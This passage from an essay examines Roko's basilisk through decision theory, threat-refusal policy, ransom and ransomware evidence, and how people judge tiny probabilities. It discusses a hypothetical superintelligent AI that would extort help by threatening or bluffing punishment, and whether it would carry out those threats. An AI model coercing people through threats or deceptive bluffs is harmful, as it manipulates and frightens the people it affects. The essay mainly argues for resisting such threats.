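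DiGiovanni's argument is about doing good for everyone, whereas a person afraid of the basilisk has a much narrower question about their own future. But that person may face a similar problem. They hear first about an AI that punishes refusal, then about one that punishes help, then about simulations that do either. Each discovery can change which choice looks safer, and there is no reason to think the list is complete.

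One objection is that ordinary decisions also have unforeseen consequences, yet people are not clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison becomes unjustified when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Buying flood insurance easily passes this test. Whether obeying an imagined AI passes depends on whether the motive to exist outweighs the other considerations, and Horosphere and the other participants could not agree on that.

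Another commenter argued that cluelessness makes no practical difference. If people are not clueless, they should do what they already thought best, and if they are, nothing else is better, so they may as well do the same thing. Others replied that cluelessness removes the reason for thinking that act best in the first place. This matters for threats, because fear of the punishment was the only reason to obey. What people would give up by obeying is a separate reason not to obey, and it remains even if the possible punishments give no reason either way.

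### Entries in a 2026 competition

In August 2026, the EA Forum invited people to attack DiGiovanni's argument during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results cluelessness critiques competition* that there were 76 entries and that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds.

One of the winning essays showed that even people with imprecise credences can reject some acts. If an act isn't the best on any of their probabilities, then under standard assumptions some random choice between other acts has a higher expected value on all of those probabilities. This doesn't settle what to do about the punishers, because each act is best on some of the probabilities.

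Magnus Vinding's essay proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One measure he gives as an example divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges of expected value by half the combined width of the ranges. With a punishment of 10 million units, refusing has an expected value between −40 and −10, and helping has one between −41 and −11. The midpoints are −25 and −26, and half the combined width is 30, so the result is a very weak preference of 1/30 for refusing, which comes entirely from the one unit that helping loses. One judge worried that the edges of such ranges are too vague for the measure to be very useful.

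A third essay defended bracketing, the idea that people should base decisions on the consequences they are not clueless about. In its version, the decision-maker considers whether an act is better or worse for each person, and sets aside anyone for whom this is unclear. This would exclude the threatened person entirely, including what they would give up by helping. One judge suggested considering separate moments in people's lives instead. Helping is clearly worse for the threatened person at the moment they make the sacrifice, while its effect on their later life is unknown, so under this version they should refuse.

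## The reply that threats should be refused as a matter of policy

Blackmailers make threats in the hope that someone will give in, so they have little reason to threaten people who never do. Some critics of the basilisk therefore think that people should refuse to obey it as a matter of policy, even if they cannot say how likely the punishment is. This argument does not apply to asteroids, because a policy of ignoring them would not make one less likely to hit the Earth.

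### The threat game

Suppose a criminal is deciding whether to threaten a shopkeeper. The criminal would lose 1 unit through the effort of making the threat. If the shopkeeper paid, the criminal would gain 20 units and the shopkeeper would lose 20. If the shopkeeper refused, the criminal could smash up the shop. The criminal would then lose another 5 units through effort and risk of arrest, and the shopkeeper would lose 100.

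| What happens | Criminal | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the shopkeeper pays | +19 | −20 |
| Threat, refusal, and the criminal gives up | −1 | 0 |
| Threat, refusal, and the criminal smashes the shop | −6 | −100 |

If the criminal knows that this shopkeeper never pays, the best possible result of a threat is −1, so it is better not to make one. The shopkeeper then loses nothing, while a neighbour who is known to pay loses 20 every time a criminal comes along.

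Once the shopkeeper has refused, smashing the shop only lowers the criminal's total from −1 to −6. Game theorists call a threat non-credible if the person making it would have no reason to carry it out when the time came.

Real criminals do carry out threats, often to protect a reputation. If smashing one shop makes each of ten other shopkeepers 10 percentage points more likely to pay, the criminal gains 10 × 0.1 × 20 = 20 units on average, at a cost of 5. Reputation can also make criminals keep their promises. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) examines software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It concludes that, unless returning files is very expensive, criminals maximise profit by returning them to everyone who pays, because victims will pay more if they expect to get their files back.

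Another way to make a threat credible is to commit to it in advance, for example by hiring a gang that will smash the shop after any refusal and cannot be called off.

A shopkeeper who usually refuses may still attract threats. Let *q* be the chance that the shopkeeper pays. A criminal who never carries out threats can expect 20*q* − 1 units, which is a profit if *q* is above 5%. A criminal who always carries them out can expect 25*q* − 6, which is a profit only if *q* is above 24%. A shopkeeper who pays 10% of the time would therefore deter only the second criminal.

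### An AI with nobody left to persuade

By the time the basilisk exists, everyone has already helped or failed to help, so the AI can choose only between the last two rows of the table. If it cares only about the effects of its actions, it will choose the one that uses fewer resources and punish nobody.

Reputation makes little difference here, because the AI already exists and no longer needs help being created. It might want people to fear it for some other purpose, but it could frighten them by announcing rules and punishing anyone who broke them, without searching for people who did the wrong thing before the rules existed.

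The remaining possibility is commitment. An AI cannot commit to anything before it exists, so the commitment would have to come from the way it reasons. This is why defenders of the basilisk rely on timeless decision theory and the comparison with Newcomb's problem.

### Ignoring blackmail

Timeless reasoning might give an AI a reason to carry out its threats, but it might also give people a reason to refuse them. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said that the obvious solution was to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other. The shopkeeper who pays is worse off than if the criminal had never turned up, so the criminal's demand is blackmail.

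Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after Yudkowsky's theory, generalises the idea. Someone who follows it chooses the best policy, meaning a plan for every situation, instead of the best act in the current situation. Before being threatened, most shopkeepers would choose a policy of refusing, if criminals could tell and would leave them alone. According to the theory, they should follow that policy even when a criminal is standing in the shop.

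To illustrate how to resist a demand, Yudkowsky has described a game in which two people can share $10 only if they agree how to divide it. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky, who thinks $5 is fair, would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and so would gain nothing by asking for more than a fair share. The criminal's fair share of the shopkeeper's money is nothing, so by the same reasoning the shopkeeper should pay so rarely that making the threat is not worth the effort.

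One difficulty is that both sides can use this strategy. If the shopkeeper has committed to refusing whatever happens, and the criminal has committed to punishing every refusal, the criminal will smash the shop. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. Horosphere worried that the basilisk had already done so. Yudkowsky thinks this race to commit occurs only between agents foolish enough to back down when the other side seems committed, since committing early gains nothing against someone who ignores it.

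This answer is plausible, but it describes how ideal reasoners should behave, and a real AI might not reason this way. Yudkowsky also acknowledged in his reply to Roko that he could not yet formally prove that ignoring blackmail was the right solution.

### Why the AI might only bluff

An AI could benefit from people's fear without punishing anyone, which was already a difficulty for the comparison with Newcomb's problem. In the LessWrong discussion that Horosphere started, one participant argued that bluffing would be the AI's best option unless people could recognise it.

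The numbers from the threat game show how much would depend on this. Let *a* be the chance that someone helps an AI that would really punish them, and *b* the chance that they help one that is bluffing. Being an AI that punishes is worthwhile only if

20 × (*a* − *b*) > 5 × (1 − *a*).

The left side is the value of the extra help, and the right side is the average loss from punishing people who refuse. If a frightened person has a 30% chance of helping whether the threat is real or a bluff, the left side is zero and the right side is 3.5, so the AI does better by bluffing. If the person could recognise a bluff, and had a 60% chance of helping under a real threat but 30% under a bluff, the AI would gain 6 and lose only 2 by making the threat real.

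The participant thought that no human could understand a superintelligent AI well enough to recognise a bluff. People who had thought about the basilisk only in general terms, without doing any mathematics, were far from understanding it that well, and the AI would know this.

According to the same participant, someone objected that an AI might still punish people if there was a small chance that doing so was worthwhile, and asked whether it could really make that chance as low as 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes," on the grounds that a superintelligence would know that the person had no way of telling.

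This second-hand report of a brief remark is not much evidence for such an extreme number, though the reasoning behind the number is better. Horosphere answers that a rough understanding of the AI might be enough. That works only if people can use that understanding to tell an AI that punishes from one that bluffs, and both would want people to be afraid.

### Do ransoms lead to more kidnapping?

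The claim that giving in encourages more threats can be tested against real cases of extortion. Since 1973, US policy has been to make no concessions to terrorists who take hostages, partly to deter hostage-taking.

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) examined whether kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to more kidnappings. They used a statistical model that estimates the rate of kidnappings and allows it to change suddenly at certain dates. They applied it to three groups of countries, which Jenkins (2018) describes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation. The next table shows how often kidnappers won concessions, with the first group split into its two countries.

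| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two groups overlap, since both include countries such as France and Germany. Brandt and colleagues found that kidnappers' successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. An earlier study, Brandt and Sandler's *Hostage taking* (2009), also found that past concessions did more to increase later kidnappings than the other factors it considered.

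By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covered 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had captured since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. It concluded that kidnappings mostly reflected instability in places such as Iraq and Syria.

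These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many people from each country were in dangerous places. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group over time. But a spreading war could increase both kidnappers' successes and the number of kidnappings, even if neither caused the other.

Jenkins gives several reasons why refusing might not protect a country's citizens. Kidnappers often seize whoever is available, sometimes without knowing the victim's nationality. Some don't know about the American policy or don't believe it, and some want publicity more than money. Kidnappers took only about eight Americans a year between 1970 and 2016, which makes any effect of the policy hard to measure. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, and that catching the kidnappers matters most.

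In the 1970s, Argentina's government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead of officials. Companies paid, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

Both sets of findings could be right, because ransoms could increase kidnapping overall even if one country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens. In the threat game, refusing protects the shopkeeper only if the criminal knows who refuses and has nothing else to gain.

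A ransom can also pay for further attacks. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* describes research on JNIM, a jihadist group in West Africa whose attacks briefly became more frequent or more intense after two ransom payments. The researchers warned against generalising from this. The basilisk is a more extreme case, because the "ransom" is help in creating the extorter.

### Most ransomware victims now refuse

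Ransomware provides a newer test, because the share of victims who pay has fallen. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports estimates by Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, that about 79% of victims paid in 2022, 72% in 2023, 64% in 2024 and 29% in 2025.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the number of claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, while total payments fell by 8%. The total fell so little partly because the median payment more than quadrupled, to nearly $60,000.

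This is roughly what we would expect if refusal deters criminals only when almost universal. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) estimated that attacks would remain profitable until the share of victims who paid fell to between 2.5% and 4.6%. Even the record low of 29% is more than six times the higher figure. The trend doesn't show that refusing is useless, since there might have been even more attacks if more victims had paid. Criminals may also have turned to victims who were less likely to pay, which alone would lower the payment rate.

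It is less clear whether paying makes the same victim a target again. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that it does, because criminals learn who will pay. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, recorded by the police or a security firm, and 237 transcripts of negotiations. It found that criminals rarely extorted the same victim again. Reinfections occurred in 3.6% of all cases, and further negotiation after payment in 7.6%. Only 2.5% of the victims who paid never received a key to unlock their files.

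The study did not test whether one victim's payment leads to attacks on others. Dey and Lahiri's *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* explores this with a mathematical model in which each firm that pays gives criminals a reason to attack more firms. A victim who thinks only about their own files may therefore pay even when everyone would be better off if nobody paid.

### When refusing could be ruinous

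Kidnappings show that refusing a threat can seriously harm the person threatened. In New America's data on hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) were freed, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The groups' hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference, but New America thinks the British and American governments' refusal to make concessions also contributed.

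In the threat game, a shopkeeper who already faces a threat would lose 20 by paying and 100 if the criminal smashed the shop. If the shopkeeper cares only about this encounter, paying is better when refusing has more than a 20% chance of getting the shop smashed.

The same numbers can be used to compare policies. Suppose criminals would threaten a known payer on 100 occasions. The payer loses 100 × 20 = 2,000 units. A known refuser loses 100 units each time a criminal makes the threat anyway and carries it out, so refusing is better if this happens fewer than 20 times.

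The size of the punishment still matters. If it were 10 million units instead of 100, refusing would be better only if it led to punishment on fewer than one in 500,000 of these occasions. Anyone who defends refusing the basilisk on these grounds therefore has to show that the policy makes punishment extremely unlikely, which is the aim of the argument about bluffing. A policy of refusal also can't deter an AI that would punish people out of spite, even if it gained nothing. Defenders would need a separate reason to think such an AI unlikely.

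### People who have not committed in advance

Some organisations rule out giving in before anyone threatens them. North Carolina law bars public bodies from making ransomware payments. One official told The Record, in *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*, that the law takes the decision "off the table".

Horosphere worried that someone who had already thought deeply about the basilisk might be too late to make such a commitment. One reply is that a prediction of what someone will do does not depend on when they made up their mind. If the AI can predict people accurately, it will predict refusal for anyone who will refuse, including someone who decides to do so today. If it can't, the timeless argument for punishing them is much weaker.

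Another participant told Horosphere that acting on these fears was a choice. Horosphere asked whether people always have that choice. Some may not, since a person can sincerely intend to refuse and still give in when frightened enough. An AI that predicted this would treat them as someone who gives in to threats.

Governments have the same problem. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages released from Lebanon, despite its public policy against concessions. International rules also forbid concessions to terrorists, but Shortland and Keatinge say in *Closing the Gap* that important signatories ignore these rules and put saving lives first. These exceptions give kidnappers good reason to doubt that a government will refuse their demands.

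It should be easier to keep refusing the basilisk than to refuse a kidnapper, because nobody is holding a relative hostage or calling with a deadline, and a person can refuse by living as before.

### Acausal normalcy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offers a broader reason not to expect this kind of extortion. Stories about acausal trade often involve two distant civilisations that simulate each other to strike a bargain. Critch's *acausal normalcy* argues that this is inefficient. Each civilisation could instead reason about which norms nearly all civilisations would accept, much as human moral philosophers do. These norms could include refusing certain kinds of trade.

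Critch uses Payor's lemma, a result in logic, to answer the worry that such reasoning would never end because each side has to think about what the other thinks about it. Suppose a group will follow a norm if it can prove this statement: "If we can prove that we will follow the norm, then we will follow it." The lemma, which has a six-line proof, implies that the group will follow the norm without anyone having to simulate anyone else.

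Critch expects many of these norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's home or a country's border. Crossing a boundary would require the consent of whoever is on the other side. Controlling people by threatening to torture them would clearly break such a norm.

Critch does not claim that every AI would obey such norms, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and follow them. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, added in the comments that most participants in acausal trade might be AIs that other civilisations created by accident and failed to control, which would make it even harder to guess what they would agree on.

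Horosphere found the idea comforting but feared that the norms might protect only minds that can take part in this sort of reasoning. Superintelligent AIs could agree not to torture one another and still treat humans as we treat the microbes we kill with soap.

One possible reply is that a norm protecting everyone is simpler than one that excludes less capable minds, so more civilisations would arrive at it. Horosphere answered that other things besides simplicity make a norm widely accepted. An AI might also avoid excluding less capable minds in case still more capable minds excluded it in turn, but Horosphere was unsure whether an AI would need to worry about this.

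If Horosphere is right, Critch's norms give humans no protection. But an AI that ignored the norms would still need a reason to use resources to torture people who could no longer help or hinder it. People have a reason to kill microbes, because microbes can make them ill.

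## Where a figure such as 1% comes from, and how people react to it

The people who argued about the basilisk gave very different figures for it. Roko put his own chance of being harmed at about 1 in 500. Horosphere thought a person's response might change the chance of punishment by more than 1 in 100, while another participant guessed 1 in 10 billion. None of them had measured anything. The rule for flood barriers leads to completely different decisions at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 10 billion, so it matters whether people can tell such probabilities apart by judgement alone.

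### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

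The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates found through a website for survey volunteers. Its research director, Ezra Karger, says in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that it later asked the same people again in a different way. This time it first showed them about ten unlikely events with their probabilities, including dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The table gives the median answers.

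| Who answered | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, first survey | 5% | 2% |
| Public, after seeing the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction from AI, although nobody had told them anything new about AI, war or disease.

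The second survey gave examples and also asked for odds instead of a percentage, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. When the institute later removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger says they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is much use in an expected value calculation.

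Examples can improve an estimate, though. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez knew something about allergies that helped her make the comparison, and nobody has similar experience of human extinction.

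The lower answers are not obviously better. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that a large asteroid has about a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year. That is about one in 13 million between 2022 and 2100. The public's second answer is slightly lower than this, even though it covers extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

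The higher answers can be just as odd. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI. Asked whether she thought the chance of AI causing human extinction was zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

When Karger spoke, the institute had not yet tried the second kind of question on experts or superforecasters. They are more used to thinking about probabilities, and many had settled views before the tournament, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. But it could still be large. If the second kind of question lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

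Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In a later project, about 11 people on each side spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They looked for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement, but expected the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

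The track records of the experts and superforecasters also give no reason to believe one group over the other. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term tournament questions that the institute could check by mid-2025.

People normally treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans. Someone who has spent weeks thinking about the basilisk therefore gives it too much weight, while most people who have never heard of it treat its probability as zero. Neither group is well placed to judge whether the probability is 1% or one in a billion.

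### Does an unproven claim deserve 1%?

Someone who can't disprove a claim may feel that giving it less than 1% would be overconfident. The philosopher David Thorstad calls one use of this feeling the "nontrivial probability gambit" and criticises it in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025).

Thorstad criticises longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be one of our main priorities. Many longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. If it is true, getting through the next few centuries could secure a huge future. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has produced enough evidence for it. He complains that some longtermists, instead of offering more evidence, reply that the hypothesis must have at least a modest probability, and that this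 is enough because the stakes are so high.

One of them is the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Suppose we are 99% confident in a theory on which preventing extinction is worth 1 unit, and give 1% to a theory on which it is worth a million. The expected value is

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 10,000.99.

Almost all of this comes from the theory we think is probably wrong. Chappell concludes that we can dismiss a high-stakes theory only if its probability is extremely small or another possibility with equally high stakes points the other way.

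Thorstad replies that it is easy to make up high-stakes theories. He invents a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which all future people will spend their lives tied up while Christmas carols play nonstop. He would give this a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. At most 100 theories that contradict one another can each have a 1% chance. There are far more than 100 detailed stories about the distant future, so most of them must have much lower probabilities, and a particular story needs evidence to get as high as 1%.

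The time of perils hypothesis also contains several claims. In the versions that make the future most valuable, the risk of extinction is perhaps 10% to 20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and stays that low for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think it is obvious that these claims together deserve a probability of 1%, or even 10<sup>−15</sup>.

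He adds that each repetition of the gambit weakens the argument. If an argument needs eight doubtful claims and each has a 1% chance given the earlier ones, their combined probability is 10<sup>−16</sup>. That is below 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, the threshold Monton suggested for ignoring a probability.

Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He had offered the 1% as an illustration for readers who already accepted roughly that figure, and had not tried to persuade anybody who thought the probability negligible. He objected that Thorstad had called the hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive", as if that were enough to set it aside. He also thought the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. He denied that people who start with a low probability can demand that everyone else do the arguing. In his view, anyone who wants to change another person's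 mind has to offer reasons, whichever of them has the higher figure.

Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and a critic can't dismiss the basilisk just by saying that it is probably false. But Thorstad's objection applies to anyone who starts from 1% because it sounds modest. Chappell also dismisses the claims of Pascal's mugger by giving them a vanishingly small probability. So he and Thorstad agree that some high-stakes claims deserve almost no credence, but disagree about which ones.

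People may choose 1% partly because they count in percentages. AGB, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum with a background in finance, points out that bankers often count in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If everyone did, the usual figure for "very unlikely" might be one basis point (0.01%) instead of 1%.

AGB questioned the claim that nobody can be more than 99% sure that humanity will die out within a billion years, since a person can reach a very low chance of survival without being dogmatic. Suppose civilisation has a 50% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, then a 50% chance of lasting 20,000 more, then 40,000 more, and so on. Lasting a billion years would mean surviving 16 or 17 of these periods, which has about a 0.001% chance of happening.

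Another user replied that the low number is only as reliable as the method behind it. A fair coin has about a one in a billion chance of landing heads 30 times in a row. But a coin from a stranger's pocket might be a trick coin that always lands heads. If one in 10,000 such coins is a trick coin, the chance of 30 heads is about one in 10,000.

### When the argument for a tiny probability is wrong

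Ord and colleagues turn this thought into a formula. Suppose a scientific report says that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it does have a flaw, the catastrophe is still very unlikely, and they give it a one in a thousand chance in that case too. The overall probability is

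(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times what the report said. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation would be that the report was wrong.

The next table keeps the two one in a thousand figures and changes the report's estimate.

| What the report says | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
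| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a million | About 2 in a million |
| One in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

Correcting for the chance of a mistake hardly changes the figure for an ordinary risk. The correction matters when the reported figure is far below the chance of a mistake, and then it nearly always raises the figure, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher. By the same reasoning, it would lower a figure very close to 100%.

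One in a thousand may be a low guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious mistakes is probably higher. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly.

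A correct calculation can still give the wrong answer if scientists have left something out. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one type of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

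The same problem came up with particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter too. An influential analysis put the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

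The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth not having been destroyed by natural collisions in space. But even if such disasters were common, the only people around to notice would be on planets that had escaped them, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, though it depended on further theories that could also be wrong.

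*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> that it would produce a dangerous black hole. If there is a one in a trillion chance that the underlying physics is wrong in a relevant way, that possibility matters far more than the 10<sup>−40</sup>.

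Ord and colleagues wanted more work on the chance of a mistake, but they don't conclude that the collider was dangerous. They praise the black-hole analysis for giving three separate arguments, all of which would have to fail for its conclusion to fail. The first is that black holes that small would evaporate. The second is that any that did not evaporate could not have lost their electric charge either, and charged ones from natural collisions would already have done visible damage. The third is that, if both of these are wrong, black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

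Some tiny probabilities need little correction. A lottery company can rely on a one in ten million chance because it understands the machine and can compare its predictions with thousands of draws. The paper's own argument might be wrong too, but allowing for that changes the estimate less than one might expect. If there is a 90% chance that we should accept the one in a billion figure and a 10% chance that we should use one in a million instead, the average is still about one in ten million.

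### The same correction for opposite punishments

Someone who gives the basilisk a 1 in 10 billion chance should also allow for a mistake in their reasoning. If they think there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the punishment if they have made one, the total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 100,000 times their original estimate. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that the basilisk is impossible.

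A small chance of being punished for refusing isn't yet a reason to obey, because a mistake about how future AIs behave could also mean that one of them punishes people for helping. The table starts with a person who thinks both punishments are extremely unlikely, but that punishment for refusing is twice as likely as punishment for helping.

| | Punished for refusing | Punished for helping | Probability difference |
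|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 2 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Allowing for a mistake that affects both equally | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 billion |
| Allowing for a mistake that affects refusing twice as much | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 200,000 |

In the second row, both dangers are far more likely, but the advantage of obeying is as small as before. The third row is different because the person thinks that, even if they have misunderstood AIs, punishment for refusing would still be twice as likely as punishment for obeying. They need a reason to think so, and the AI's wish to exist may be one, which brings back the dispute about whether opposite punishments cancel.

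Ord and colleagues face a similar worry, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for this to happen, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. A collider is harder to dismiss this way because the feared process starts only if somebody switches the collider on.

The formula can also lower a figure. Suppose an argument for the basilisk yields a 1% chance of punishment, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is sound, and otherwise they give the punishment one in a billion. The total is then

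(0.01 × 0.1) + (0.000000001 × 0.9) ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. Strong doubt about the argument has reduced the estimate only by a factor of ten. To get near one in a billion, the person would have to give the argument less than about a one in 10 million chance of being sound. Horosphere could fairly ask how anyone can be that sure. The critics' best answer is that some necessary step, such as an AI wanting to punish people for the past, has hardly any evidence behind it, so 1% was never a reasonable result of the argument in the first place.

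### Karnofsky's adjustment

Another approach is to correct the expected value instead of the probability. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, does this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). His first example compares a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more.

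A beer-rating website dealt with this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. If we apply its formula to the two restaurants, we get:

- three reviews: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97
- 200 reviews: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70

The imaginary reviews act as a prior, and the fewer real reviews there are, the more the prior counts.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of an action. In his example, our experience of past actions gives a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values are spread) of 1. Somebody now estimates that a new action is worth *X*, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of *s*. If the error also follows a bell curve, we should expect the action to be worth

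*X* ÷ (1 + *s*²).

| Estimated value | Standard deviation of the error | Value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In the last two rows the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. Karnofsky thinks Pascal's mugging is such a case. If so, the error grows with the claim, so *s* equals *X* and the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). For large claims this is about 1 ÷ *X*, so a mugger who promises a hundred times as much gives Pascal about a hundredth of the reason to pay.

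This explains why the homeowner can use the flood figure almost as it stands, while a person worried about the basilisk should not do the same with a guess. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* makes the same distinction, using "risk" for probabilities that come from a well-understood model and "uncertainty" for cases where parts of the model are missing. Someone can put 50% on both a coin toss and a wild guess, but new information is much more likely to change the second figure.

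However, the result for the mugger depends heavily on the bell curves, in which values far from the centre are so rare that almost any other explanation of a huge estimate is more likely. If a few actions matter enormously more than the rest, a prior that allows for them will shrink large claims less. The result also depends a good deal on the assumption that the error is as large as the claim, though this seems fair for a stranger with a story about magic.

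Karnofsky also admits that it is hard to choose a prior. A charity that treats children for worms could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and each comparison would give a different answer. He says he trusts his objections to rough estimates more than this way of formalising them. The adjustment is therefore more useful as a warning about guesses than as a way to calculate what obeying the basilisk is worth.

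### Paying to avoid an electric shock

Even people who know a probability exactly may not respond to it sensibly if the outcome frightens them. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Others answered the same question about losing $20. These were the median answers.

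| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

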